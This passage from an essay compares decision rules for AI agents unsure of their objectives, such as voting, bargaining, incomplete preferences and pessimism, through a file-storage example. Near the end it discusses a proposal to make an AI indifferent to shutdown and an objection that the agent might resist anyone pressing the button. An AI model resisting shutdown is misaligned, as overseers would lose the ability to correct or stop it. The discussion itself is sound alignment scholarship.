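| Ask first | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| Archive | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| Do nothing | 0.12 | −1.39 |

Under both rules, the agent deletes the files. In the Borda count, asking ranks second under all three hypotheses and earns 2 points from each. Deletion earns 3 points under H1 and none under the others, so it wins whenever credence in H1 exceeds two-thirds. Deletion's last place under H2 would count the same if the loss were 1 instead of 200.

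Variance voting uses the sizes of payoffs, but only relative to other payoffs under the same hypothesis. Under H1, where all the payoffs lie between 0 and 10, deletion beats asking by 2 points, which the rule converts into 0.53 standard deviations. Under H2, deletion falls short by 202 points, or 2.31 standard deviations. After weighting by credence, the 2-point gain counts for 0.48 and the 202-point loss for only 0.21.

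If the agent can only delete the files or leave them alone, both rules reduce to a majority vote, and the agent deletes the files even though deletion has an expected value of −11.

The results also depend on how the agent lists its options. Suppose it treats eight dates for postponing the job as eight extra options, each with the same payoffs as doing nothing. This makes asking win the Borda count by 9.92 to 9.90, if tied options earn half a point each. Under H2, the new options all rank between asking and deletion, which widens the gap between those two.

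Adding a single bad option can change the result of variance voting, even if the agent would never choose it. Suppose the agent could also wipe the whole disk, for a loss of 300 under every hypothesis. This widens the spread of payoffs under H1 so much that the difference between 10 and 8 carries almost no weight, and the agent asks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest measuring the spread only among options that no alternative beats or equals under every theory. That excludes wiping the disk, and the agent goes back to deleting the files.

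### A parliament of objectives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an uncertain person could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) turns this into a procedure. The delegates may propose new options, trade votes and strike deals. They vote believing that a lottery will pick the winning option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

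The imaginary lottery gives a majority a reason to negotiate, because even a small party's votes might win. Because the votes are counted normally at the end, an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and 30 per cent that the welfare of pigs matters but that of clams is negligible. She has 10 per cent credence that the welfare of both animals matters, and 20 per cent in a rule against eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

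The storage agent's parliament has 90 delegates for H1, nine for H2 and one for H3. Without a deal, the H1 delegates vote for deletion, the H2 delegates for archiving and the H3 delegate for doing nothing. The H2 delegates badly want to prevent deletion, but they have little to offer. If they and the H3 delegate all voted to ask, the expected payoff under H1 would rise by 0.26. Each H1 delegate who switched from deletion to asking would lower that payoff by 0.02. The H1 delegates would therefore give up at most 13 votes, leaving at least 77 for deletion, so deletion would still win.

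H2's delegates would have more to trade if the parliament considered many requests together. They could concede dozens of trivial matters in return for getting their way on the files. Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage of their approach, since delegates can save their bargaining power for the decisions that matter most to them.

### What happens if talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt dispense with the vote and treat the choice as a negotiation. They use a version of a solution by the mathematician John Nash, in which the agent chooses the option, or lottery over options, with the highest value of

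p₁ × log(u₁(A) − d₁) + p₂ × log(u₂(A) − d₂) + … + pₙ × log(uₙ(A) − dₙ)

Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory, u₁(A) is A's payoff under that theory, and d₁ is that theory's payoff if the talks fail. The payoffs d₁ to dₙ make up the *disagreement point*. A deal is possible only if its payoff under each theory is at least as high as that theory's payoff at this point.

The logarithm makes an exchange rate unnecessary. Multiplying every payoff under one theory by a thousand adds the same amount to the total for every option, so the choice stays the same. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' credences add up to the original theory's credence.

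When people negotiate, the outcome if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point, is usually a matter of fact. An agent's theories do not really negotiate, so someone has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including doing nothing, a lottery over each theory's top-ranked option, and a point at which every theory receives its lowest available payoff. In the storage example, these lead to very different behaviour.

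| If talks fail | The agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Do nothing | 0 |
| A lottery picks one objective's favourite, with chances equal to the credences | Delete with probability 0.89, otherwise ask | −8.9 |
| Every objective gets its lowest payoff | Toss a fair coin between deleting and asking | −1.8 |

If the agent does nothing when bargaining fails, H3 has a veto. Under H3, asking is 2 units worse than doing nothing, archiving 50 and deletion 200, so any lottery that includes one of them is worse than no deal. The agent freezes, even if its credence in H3 is one in a billion. Without H3, it would ask. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining resists fanaticism only partly. A theory with little credence can still determine the outcome if no available option is better under that theory than the disagreement point.

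The lottery favors H1. It deletes the files with probability 0.90, archives them with probability 0.09 and does nothing with probability 0.01, for an expected payoff of 9.54 under H1. Asking is worth only 8 under H1, so a deal must delete the files with a probability of at least 0.77 to match the lottery's payoff under H1. The formula gives a probability of 0.89, barely below the 0.90 that would apply without a deal.

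If the disagreement point is set at the lowest payoffs, an agent that must choose a single option will choose to ask. Allowing lotteries makes the result worse, because the agent then deletes the files half the time.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, choose their disagreement point by analogy with a market. Each theory is assigned a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it, and that share is spent as the theory recommends unless a deal with other theories would be better by its standards. This is meant to explain why many donors who are unsure about ethics divide their money. For example, Jane has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar is five times as valuable spent on deworming as on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in one on which the ratio is reversed. She would give everything to deworming if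 she maximised expected choiceworthiness, but under the market rule she gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

Negotiation matters when the theories' preferred projects cancel each other out. Suppose Jane is evenly divided between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. If she split her money equally between them, half would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the result would be no better than doing nothing under either theory. Bed nets that protect children from malaria have some value under both, so a negotiated agreement would have her spend everything on those.

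Files and trolleys can't be divided like money, so here Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket. The agent can either run the lottery that results from the negotiations or take whichever option is most likely to win it. In one of their examples, the agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours pushing a man called George in front of a trolley to save two strangers. If the agent runs the lottery, George has a one in ten chance of being killed. The three philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable.

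Their version of Nash's formula leaves out the credences, which enter only through the initial shares. The storage agent then agrees to delete the files with probability of about 0.82, and if it takes the most likely option, it deletes them for certain. Leaving out the credences also makes the result depend once again on how theories are counted, so splitting H1 into eleven identical hypotheses raises the agreed probability to about 0.88.

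Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different worry about lotteries. If the payoffs rise in proportion to the money spent, then under their rule, dividing a donation is exactly as good as tossing a weighted coin to decide where the whole sum goes. They doubt that people who are drawn to dividing it would be equally happy with the coin.

### Compromises that nobody favours

Jill's choice of the drug that relieves her patient's complaint without curing it is a *Jackson case*, named after the philosopher who devised it. In a Jackson case, an agent should choose an option it knows is not the best, because every other option would be unacceptably reckless. Susan's decision to split the vial between her two patients is a moral version. Any rule that always picks an option that some theory ranks first will get these cases wrong, which is why MacAskill and colleagues use Susan's case against My Favourite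 Theory.

Dividing resources by credence can do even worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine ten giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, with water rising. Blocking either shaft with bricks saves the animals in it and drowns the others. The agent splits its credence evenly between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and a view of Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, while blocking neither saves a little over half of each species.

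| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

They reply that bargainers would see the danger and make a deal. If the talks failed, a coin toss between the two favourites would be worth 15 on average on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both sides prefer it. The Borda count, by comparison, ties the first three options at 2 points each.

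With these numbers, the case supports bargaining only for someone who already values compromise for its own sake or who denies that the numbers in the table share a scale. If they do share one, blocking the canaries' shaft has a slightly higher expected value than blocking neither, 12.5 against 12. The deal also requires nearly equal credences, since both sides would accept the certainty of blocking neither shaft only if the agent's credence in Singer's view lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

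The storage example is a Jackson case, because asking has the highest expected value but is not the best option under any hypothesis. With a lottery as the disagreement point, H1's side would agree to asking with certainty only if the credence in H1 were below about 0.57. At 0.90, it has too little to gain from compromise. Bargaining handles Jackson cases well when the agent is torn, but much less well when the agent is fairly confident and its small remaining doubt concerns a disaster.

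### How much to decide at once

A negotiator can concede one point to win another only if both are being negotiated together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this matters with the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

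If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, she has to toss a coin for each under the bargaining rule. She might then kill someone and give the money to the homeless, which is nearly the worst combination according to both theories. If she considers the decisions together, the rule allows a trade between the theories. She lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, following each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory.

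Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence a serious defect, because any stopping point short of a plan for Jenny's entire life seems arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem when the theories treat the issues as separable. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of that rule. They softened this in the published 2024 version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, calling bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

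The same dilemma arises for Newberry and Ord's parliament. Taking decisions one at a time can produce circular choices like Ursula's, while settling everything at once is far too complex. They recommend using common sense about when to convene it. Kaczmarek and colleagues more definitely propose that the options should be all the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations, but a complete plan for life is more than anyone can decide on. For a software agent, that limit is partly a design choice, so whether it deletes a folder or asks first could depend on how many requests its designer lets it consider together.

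### Agents trained to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents that use such rules. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a high score, and here each moral theory supplied its own score. The tasks were small grid versions of the trolley problem. In the basic one, a runaway trolley will hit between one and ten people unless the agent diverts it towards a single bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology, the view that morality is made up of duties and prohibitions, counts only harm that the agent causes. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, so their results illustrate how the rules behave but not how reliably.

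In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network represents each theory. Every network receives the same budget of votes for an episode and learns to spend it for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies the votes by its credences and takes the action with the highest total. In the basic task, the agent always followed the theory with more credence, whether one person or ten stood on the track, because each network spent its whole budget on the action its theory favored. It had no other use for the votes.

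When the episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with an unknown number of people in the second, the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. The networks learned to hold back votes when the first problem was minor. This is some evidence for Newberry and Ord's claim that considering several decisions together lets each theory concentrate its influence on the decisions that matter most by its own standards.

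Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents with variance voting, and these responded to the stakes even in a single problem. Their version measures each theory's spread across all the situations the agent faces, so an episode with ten people on the track carries more weight than one with two. The storage agent measured the spread within a single decision. If it had measured the spread across a long run of requests in which losses of 200 were rare, H2 would have had much more influence over this request.

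A second task tested whether the agents could compromise. They could do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley, or divert it towards two bystanders. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism and the worst under deontology. Diverting was the middle option under deontology, and also under utilitarianism when more than two people were on the track. Apart from minor artefacts, the Nash-voting agent never diverted the trolley. It chose the best option under whichever theory had the higher credence, even if the difference was slight. When each network was trained without information about which theory it would face, the agent occasionally compromised, which suggests that tactical voting was partly responsible for the failure to compromise. The variance-voting agent diverted the trolley whenever the credences were fairly close.

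Nash voting was also hard to train, and the networks often failed to settle on stable strategies. A related design uses credences to set each theory's voting budget instead of weighting its votes, but the result depends on how the designer counts theories. Suppose a vote's cost is proportional to the square of its size, and theories can only vote in favour of options. With 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology, utilitarianism wins with 55 per cent of the vote. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20 per cent credence each, they win with a combined 54 per cent, although both still favour the same option.

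Ecoffet and Lehman reject rules that can choose at random, such as the lottery version of bargaining. They imagine a theory with 0.1 per cent credence that opposes all technology and favours shutting down the internet forever. An agent that drew lots at every step would almost certainly shut it down eventually.

Variance voting had its own failure when Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a great many people. Neither theory ever favoured pressing the button, but adding it made the agent stop diverting the trolley in many situations where it had done so before. The button scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, so it widened the range of utilitarianism's scores far more and weakened utilitarianism's vote on everything else. The same flaw made the storage agent ask when it could also wipe the disk, except that here it led to inaction. Removing the button from the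 list of options would fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to do the same in more complicated cases.

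## Acting only where the candidate objectives agree

Voting and bargaining don't need a common scale, but they still settle every conflict between objectives. An agent could instead leave some conflicts unsettled. It would prefer one option to another only if the first ranked higher on every objective it takes seriously, and otherwise it would have no preference between the two.

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a rational person may have to act while their values still conflict, without pretending to have resolved the conflict. He took a similar view of probabilities, remarking that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*). Likewise, if nothing determines the right exchange rate between objectives, an agent that picks one is choosing arbitrarily.

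An agent that refuses to make up a number can still rule some options out. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimal and maximal options. An *optimal* option is at least as good as every alternative, while a *maximal* option is one that no alternative beats. If two options cannot be compared, neither is optimal but both may be maximal. Sen recommends aiming for a maximal option, since an optimal one may not exist.

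This argument is weak for the storage example as it stands, because the example's payoffs plausibly share a scale. It is much stronger if the hypotheses represent values with no common unit, such as privacy and the preservation of records. Suppose the agent can compare payoffs within each column of the storage table but cannot add them across columns.

### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent has *incomplete preferences* if it leaves some pairs of options unranked without regarding them as equally good. The test is whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Bales and his co-authors imagine someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, and who has no preference between the two. This person then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, which makes saving the father slightly better.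 If the two options had been exactly equal, the counselling would break the tie and the person would have to save the father, but for most people it would not settle the choice.

Trivial choices can have the same structure. Someone torn between bowling and a picnic does not have to choose bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents.

In the storage example, archiving is better than doing nothing under H1 and H2 but worse under H3. Adding one point to archiving under every hypothesis doesn't change this, so the agent was not indifferent. Archiving would have to improve by more than 50 points to be better than doing nothing under all three hypotheses, while asking would need just over 2. This gap in the agent's ranking comes from disagreement between objectives that each rank every option, whereas infectious incomparability starts with a theory that leaves some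 options unranked.

### Two rules for the same preferences

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) builds a theory of choice around such gaps. The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Bewley gives the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Bewley also assumes *inertia*, meaning that the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. This would explain why people who disagree about the future rarely bet against each other, and why investors avoid ventures they find hard to evaluate.

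Applied to objectives, Bewley's rule lets an agent leave the status quo only if the move is better under every hypothesis. None of the storage agent's options meets this condition. Deletion is worse than doing nothing under H2 and H3, and archiving and asking are worse under H3. The agent therefore does nothing, as it did under maximin.

A more permissive rule rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every hypothesis. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) discusses the version for sets of probabilities, the *maximality rule*. In the storage example, this rule rejects none of the options. Deletion is best under H1, archiving under H2 and doing nothing under H3. Asking is never best, but it beats each of the others under at least two hypotheses. The agent may therefore delete the files, even though it has the same preferences as the agent that does nothing.

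Levi's own rule is stricter. As Elga reports it, an option must have the highest expected value under at least one of the probability distributions in the agent's set, and may have to meet further conditions. If the set contained only certainty in H1, certainty in H2 and certainty in H3, the first condition would allow every option except asking, which repeats the mistake about Jackson cases. Adding the agent's original credences to the set would make asking permissible.

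An advocate of incomplete preferences can deny that either agent has failed. Calculating expected loss requires a common scale for the objectives, and without one we can't show that doing nothing was worse than acting or that deletion had negative expected value. This defence is reasonable when the objectives really are incomparable, but it doesn't help an agent that could compare them and chose not to.

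Sometimes an agent has a common scale but only a rough idea of its credences. Suppose the storage agent uses the original payoffs but can only narrow its credence in H1 to a range, and splits the rest between H2 and H3 in the original ratio of nine to one.

| Credences the agent considers | Bewley's rule | Maximality rule |
|---|---|---|
| H1 between 0.80 and 0.95 | Ask | Ask |
| H1 between 0.80 and 0.995 | Ask | Ask or delete |
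| Any division among H1, H2 and H3 | Do nothing | Any of the four |

Moderate vagueness does not make the agent freeze, because asking has a higher expected value than doing nothing unless the credence in H3 exceeds one half. But it can make deletion permissible, because deleting is better than asking once the credence in H1 exceeds about 0.990. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that people lack a preference between options only when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. The agent could then use a narrow range of credences when deciding whether to interrupt someone and a wide one when deciding whether to delete their files.

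Bewley's status quo is whatever the agent was already planning to do, which is not necessarily to do nothing. Suppose the agent had planned to delete the files before it thought of H2 and H3. No alternative is better than deletion under H1, so inertia would keep the agent to its plan, and the same rule that made one agent freeze would make this one delete the files. Bewley regards inertia as consistent with rationality but not required by it, so favouring the status quo needs a separate defence.

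### A sure loss in two steps

The permissive rule can lead an agent to an outcome that is worse under every hypothesis than one it could have had. Suppose an agent can schedule an overnight archiving job or leave the files alone, which has a payoff of 0 under every hypothesis. If the job runs, the payoffs are 6, 4 and −50 under the three hypotheses. Neither option is better under all three, so the agent may schedule the job. An hour later, it can let the job run or cancel it, and cancelling has a payoff of −1 under each hypothesis. Again neither option is better under all three, so it may cancel. It is then a point worse off under every hypothesis than if it had left the files alone, and it could repeat this every night.

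Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences imply a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some other available strategy whatever happens. Petersen (2023) replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that such preferences permit a dominated strategy but don't require it. A money pump is *forcing* if the agent's preferences require every step towards a sure loss, and *non-forcing* if they merely permit the steps. The storage agent's preferences permitted it either to cancel the job or to let it run. Petersen proves that agents whose preferences contain no cycles are safe from forcing money pumps when they know what each choice will bring, even if they never look ahead.

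Elga's example involves a missed gain rather than a payment. Someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. They learn that they will receive two offers, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of rain, the expected values are

- Bet A: 15 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 15 − 25p
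- Bet B: 15 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4. The person's range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so the permissive rule lets them refuse A and then refuse B. Taking both would have earned them $5 whatever the weather.

Bewley's inertia prevents the storage agent's loss because the agent never schedules the job. But if each of Elga's bets came as a surprise, the agent would refuse both and miss the $5. With advance notice, it could compare whole plans and would accept both bets, since doing so is better than the status quo at every probability.

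Planning ahead is therefore important, even for unlikely options. Bewley describes a borrower who ignores a small chance that insurance will become available later. When it does, buying it is not better at every probability the borrower considers, so under inertia the borrower doesn't buy it. Yet borrowing slightly more at the start, and planning to buy a little insurance if it became available, would have been better at all of those probabilities.

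### Making choices depend on the past

Petersen proposes a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality* to fix this. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable from its current position and avoids any that was worse than another plan it could have followed earlier. After scheduling the archiving job, the storage agent must not cancel it, because scheduling the job and then cancelling it was always worse than leaving the files alone. The agent can still choose freely at the start. Petersen proves that agents following this rule never end up with a dominated plan, including in a broad class of cases where they are uncertain about the outcomes of their actions.

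The rule prevents dominated plans but not dangerous ones. Suppose the agent instead schedules a deletion, which its preferences also permit, and can still cancel it at a loss of 1 point. The repaired agent has to let the deletion run, because cancelling would waste that point. On the original credences and scale, letting it run has a one in ten chance of losing 200 points and an expected value of −11, compared with −1 for cancelling. An agent that inherited the same scheduled job from someone else could cancel it.

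Elga objects to this dependence on the past. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is considering bet B. In one situation she has already refused bet A, and in another nobody offered it to her. The consequences of accepting or refusing B are the same in both. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other. He argues that a plan made when she refused A would not change this, because breaking a plan matters to her only if she dislikes breaking plans.

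Elga also rejects the idea that refusing A should narrow her credences, since her choice is not evidence about the weather. He rejects betting according to the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent, because evidence too vague to support an exact probability is also too vague to support exact betting odds. He finds no acceptable way for imprecise credences to guide action, so he concludes that a perfectly rational agent's credences must be precise.

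Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both bets, and thought that forbidding this would make people's probability judgments too rigid over time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. The dispute is about whether an agent's past choices can give her a reason for her next one. Sally's refusal of A is irrelevant if only future consequences count, but it matters if rationality applies to whole plans, because it determines which plan her next choice would complete.

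A stricter repair is *resolute choice*, in which the agent picks a plan and keeps to it even when it later prefers something else. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) considers the psychological feasibility of resolute choice a fundamental problem. A designer could build the commitment into software, but the software would then keep to the plan even if the plan was bad.

Another possible drawback is that the repair removes the gaps it was meant to protect. This matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give an AI system no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that it has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent would choose a plan at the start and then act as if its preferences were complete. If the plan included preventing shutdown, the agent would resist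 anyone who tried to press the button. Petersen replied that the same plans remain permissible at the start, so the agent might choose differently if it faced the whole problem again. He added that Thornley's proposal includes other conditions to prevent interference with the button.

Petersen shows that the agent did not have to choose the plan it did, whereas Wentworth asks what it will do once it has chosen. When unforeseen options appear, an agent trying not to regret its earlier choices may have to pick one of two options it cannot compare. Petersen proves a limit on this effect in settings without chance events. However many choices the agent faces, at least one option in each class of mutually comparable options remains freely choosable.

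### Gambles on incomparable prizes

Even a single choice can be difficult when its outcome is uncertain. Bales and colleagues discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Someone has no preference between two items, A and B, and a small bonus for either one would not change that. A coin toss determines which item goes into the left-hand box, the other goes into the right-hand box, and a dollar is added to the right-hand box. The puzzle is whether the person must take the right-hand box.

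Hare leans towards saying that one must take the right-hand box. Each box is equally likely to contain A or B, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar, so it has the higher expected value whatever values one assigns to A and B. Bales and colleagues think that taking the left-hand box is also permissible. However the coin landed, the choice is either between A with a dollar and B, or between B with a dollar and A, and the person has no preference in either case. They add that Hare's requirement depends oddly on the even odds. If a die had put A in the right-hand box only on a six, his theory would allow either box, because someone who valued A far more than B would expect to do better with the left.

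The difficulty goes beyond such puzzles. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes cannot satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance. Independence, a standard axiom, requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

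Suppose an agent with two possible objectives must choose between a guaranteed 1 unit for each and a coin toss that decides which one gets 4 units and which gets none. The toss has an expected value of 2 units for each objective, so an agent that acts when both objectives agree on expected value prefers the toss. But whichever way the coin lands, one objective gets less than the guaranteed unit, so the agent does not prefer either result to the guaranteed outcome.

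### Cluelessness

The permissive rule has its most sweeping consequences when an action's effects reach far into the future. The philosopher James Lenman argued that, because most of these effects are unknowable, people who try to do good by weighing consequences are *clueless* about what to do. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, divides the problem in two. In the simple cases, an act has unpredictable effects, and we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. Helping an old lady across the road delays other travellers by a few seconds, which can change which children people conceive, and so everything those children later do. These effects do not fade with time, and the actual effects are unlikely to cancel out.

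However, they do cancel out in expectation. Helping her might lead to a better future and walking on to a worse one, but the reverse is just as plausible. If the agent gives both possibilities equal credence, only the foreseeable benefit contributes to the difference in expected value. This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours neither.

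In complex cases, there are specific reasons on both sides and no symmetry between them. Mogensen compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. By the estimates he cites, bed nets can do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. But saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might matter more than the lives saved directly.

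Mogensen argues that a reasonable person's credences about these effects should be so imprecise that at least one probability distribution in their set favours Make-A-Wish. Under the maximality rule, someone concerned only with doing the most good would then have no preference between the charities and could give to either. He admits that he can't prove credences must be this imprecise and that he relies partly on intuition. He recognises that the maximality rule permits refusing both of Elga's bets, but knows of no rival rule that is better overall.

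*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave even the old lady's case unresolved. Grilo (2026), in a forum post with the same title as Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, instead believes, like Elga, that credences should be precise, so he is untroubled by arguments for cluelessness that depend on imprecise ones. Precise credences would give every choice an answer, but when the evidence is this thin, the answer might depend on the agent's guess about whether an act raises or lowers the risk of extinction.

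Critics consider a theory that permits nearly everything a form of paralysis, because the aim of doing good no longer guides choices. Defenders consider this permissiveness honest. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends indeterminate beliefs and suggests that we may have no reason to think most actions are good, bad, or exactly neutral in expectation for the far future. If so, we can't treat the choice as either settled or a tie.

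An agent can pick an option without having a reason to prefer it. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The mule can walk to either, and would starve only if it refused to move without a reason to prefer one. Mogensen's donor can give to whichever charity they heard about first. The maximality rule never requires an agent to freeze, and the freezing in the storage example came from Bewley's inertia.

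When a program's preferences permit every option, its method of picking among them determines what it does. If the storage agent chose at random among its four permitted options, it would delete the files a quarter of the time. Under the original credences and scale, choosing at random has an expected value of about 0.4, compared with 7.36 for asking. A person who picks arbitrarily between two charities loses nothing by their own standards, but an agent may lose a great deal if its objectives can in fact be compared.

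## Planning for the worst plausible objective

A pessimistic agent picks the action with the best worst case over a set of plausible hypotheses. Unlike a maximin agent, it can drop hypotheses that the evidence makes improbable enough. The best argument for pessimism is that an agent tends to overestimate the value of the actions it chooses, even if the world is not hostile.

### The optimiser's curse

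*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if its estimates are right on average. An option may have the highest estimate because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so picking the highest estimate favours overestimated options.

Suppose two options are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The agent picks the option with the higher estimate. There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is 10, and otherwise both are −10. The estimate for the chosen option therefore averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5, although the option is worth 0.

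The effect grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors with three options and 1.54 times with ten. It shrinks if the errors are positively correlated or if one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 *Correction* puts the disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart.

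Disappointment alone does no damage, since the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. The curse becomes dangerous when the agent could have safely done nothing. Suppose an agent considers ten plans that would each lose 5 points, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate averages −5 + 15.4 = 10.4. About 97 per cent of the time, at least one plan looks better than doing nothing, and the agent loses 5 points if it acts on one. A capable agent searching thousands of plans with a roughly learned objective is even more likely to find one that looks good only because of an error.

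However, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, not pessimism. The prior is what the agent believed about such options before it made the estimate. If the agent knows that plans of this kind are worth −5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, it should move each estimate four-fifths of the way towards −5. An estimate of 10.4 becomes −1.9, so the agent does nothing. It would act only on an estimate above 20.

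Ben-Haim asks where these priors should come from. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the whole group of options. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this method, and so did a similar article published a year later.

Ben-Haim's alternative doesn't use probabilities. The agent sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest multiple of its typical error without the result falling below that minimum. Suppose one plan has an estimated value of 10 and a typical error of 20, and another has an estimate of 6 and a typical error of 4. If the agent needs at least 0, the plans can withstand errors of 0.5 and 1.5 times their typical size, so it picks the second. If it needs at least 5.5, they can withstand 0.225 and 0.125 times, so it picks the first. Raising the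 minimum can therefore lead an agent that plans for bad cases to choose a riskier plan.

The optimizer's curse gives an agent reason to distrust its estimates, but it supports worst-case planning only if the agent has no prior good enough to correct them. In the storage example, the expected values already include that correction if the credences are sound, so the curse supports pessimism there only if the agent doubts its credences.

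### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter define an agent of this kind mathematically. It is uncertain about *world-models*. A world-model predicts what the agent will observe next, and how much reward it will receive, from everything it has done and observed so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

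1. It updates its credence in each world-model on the evidence so far.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them in that order until their combined credence exceeds a fixed share, β.
3. For each policy, or complete plan of action, it calculates the expected future reward under every model it kept. The lowest of these figures is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

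In symbols, the agent maximises

min V(π, ν), over the models ν that it kept

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true, with later rewards counting for less. The agent is pessimistic about which model is true but not about luck. If a model includes a one in a million chance of an accident, the agent gives the accident that weight under that model.

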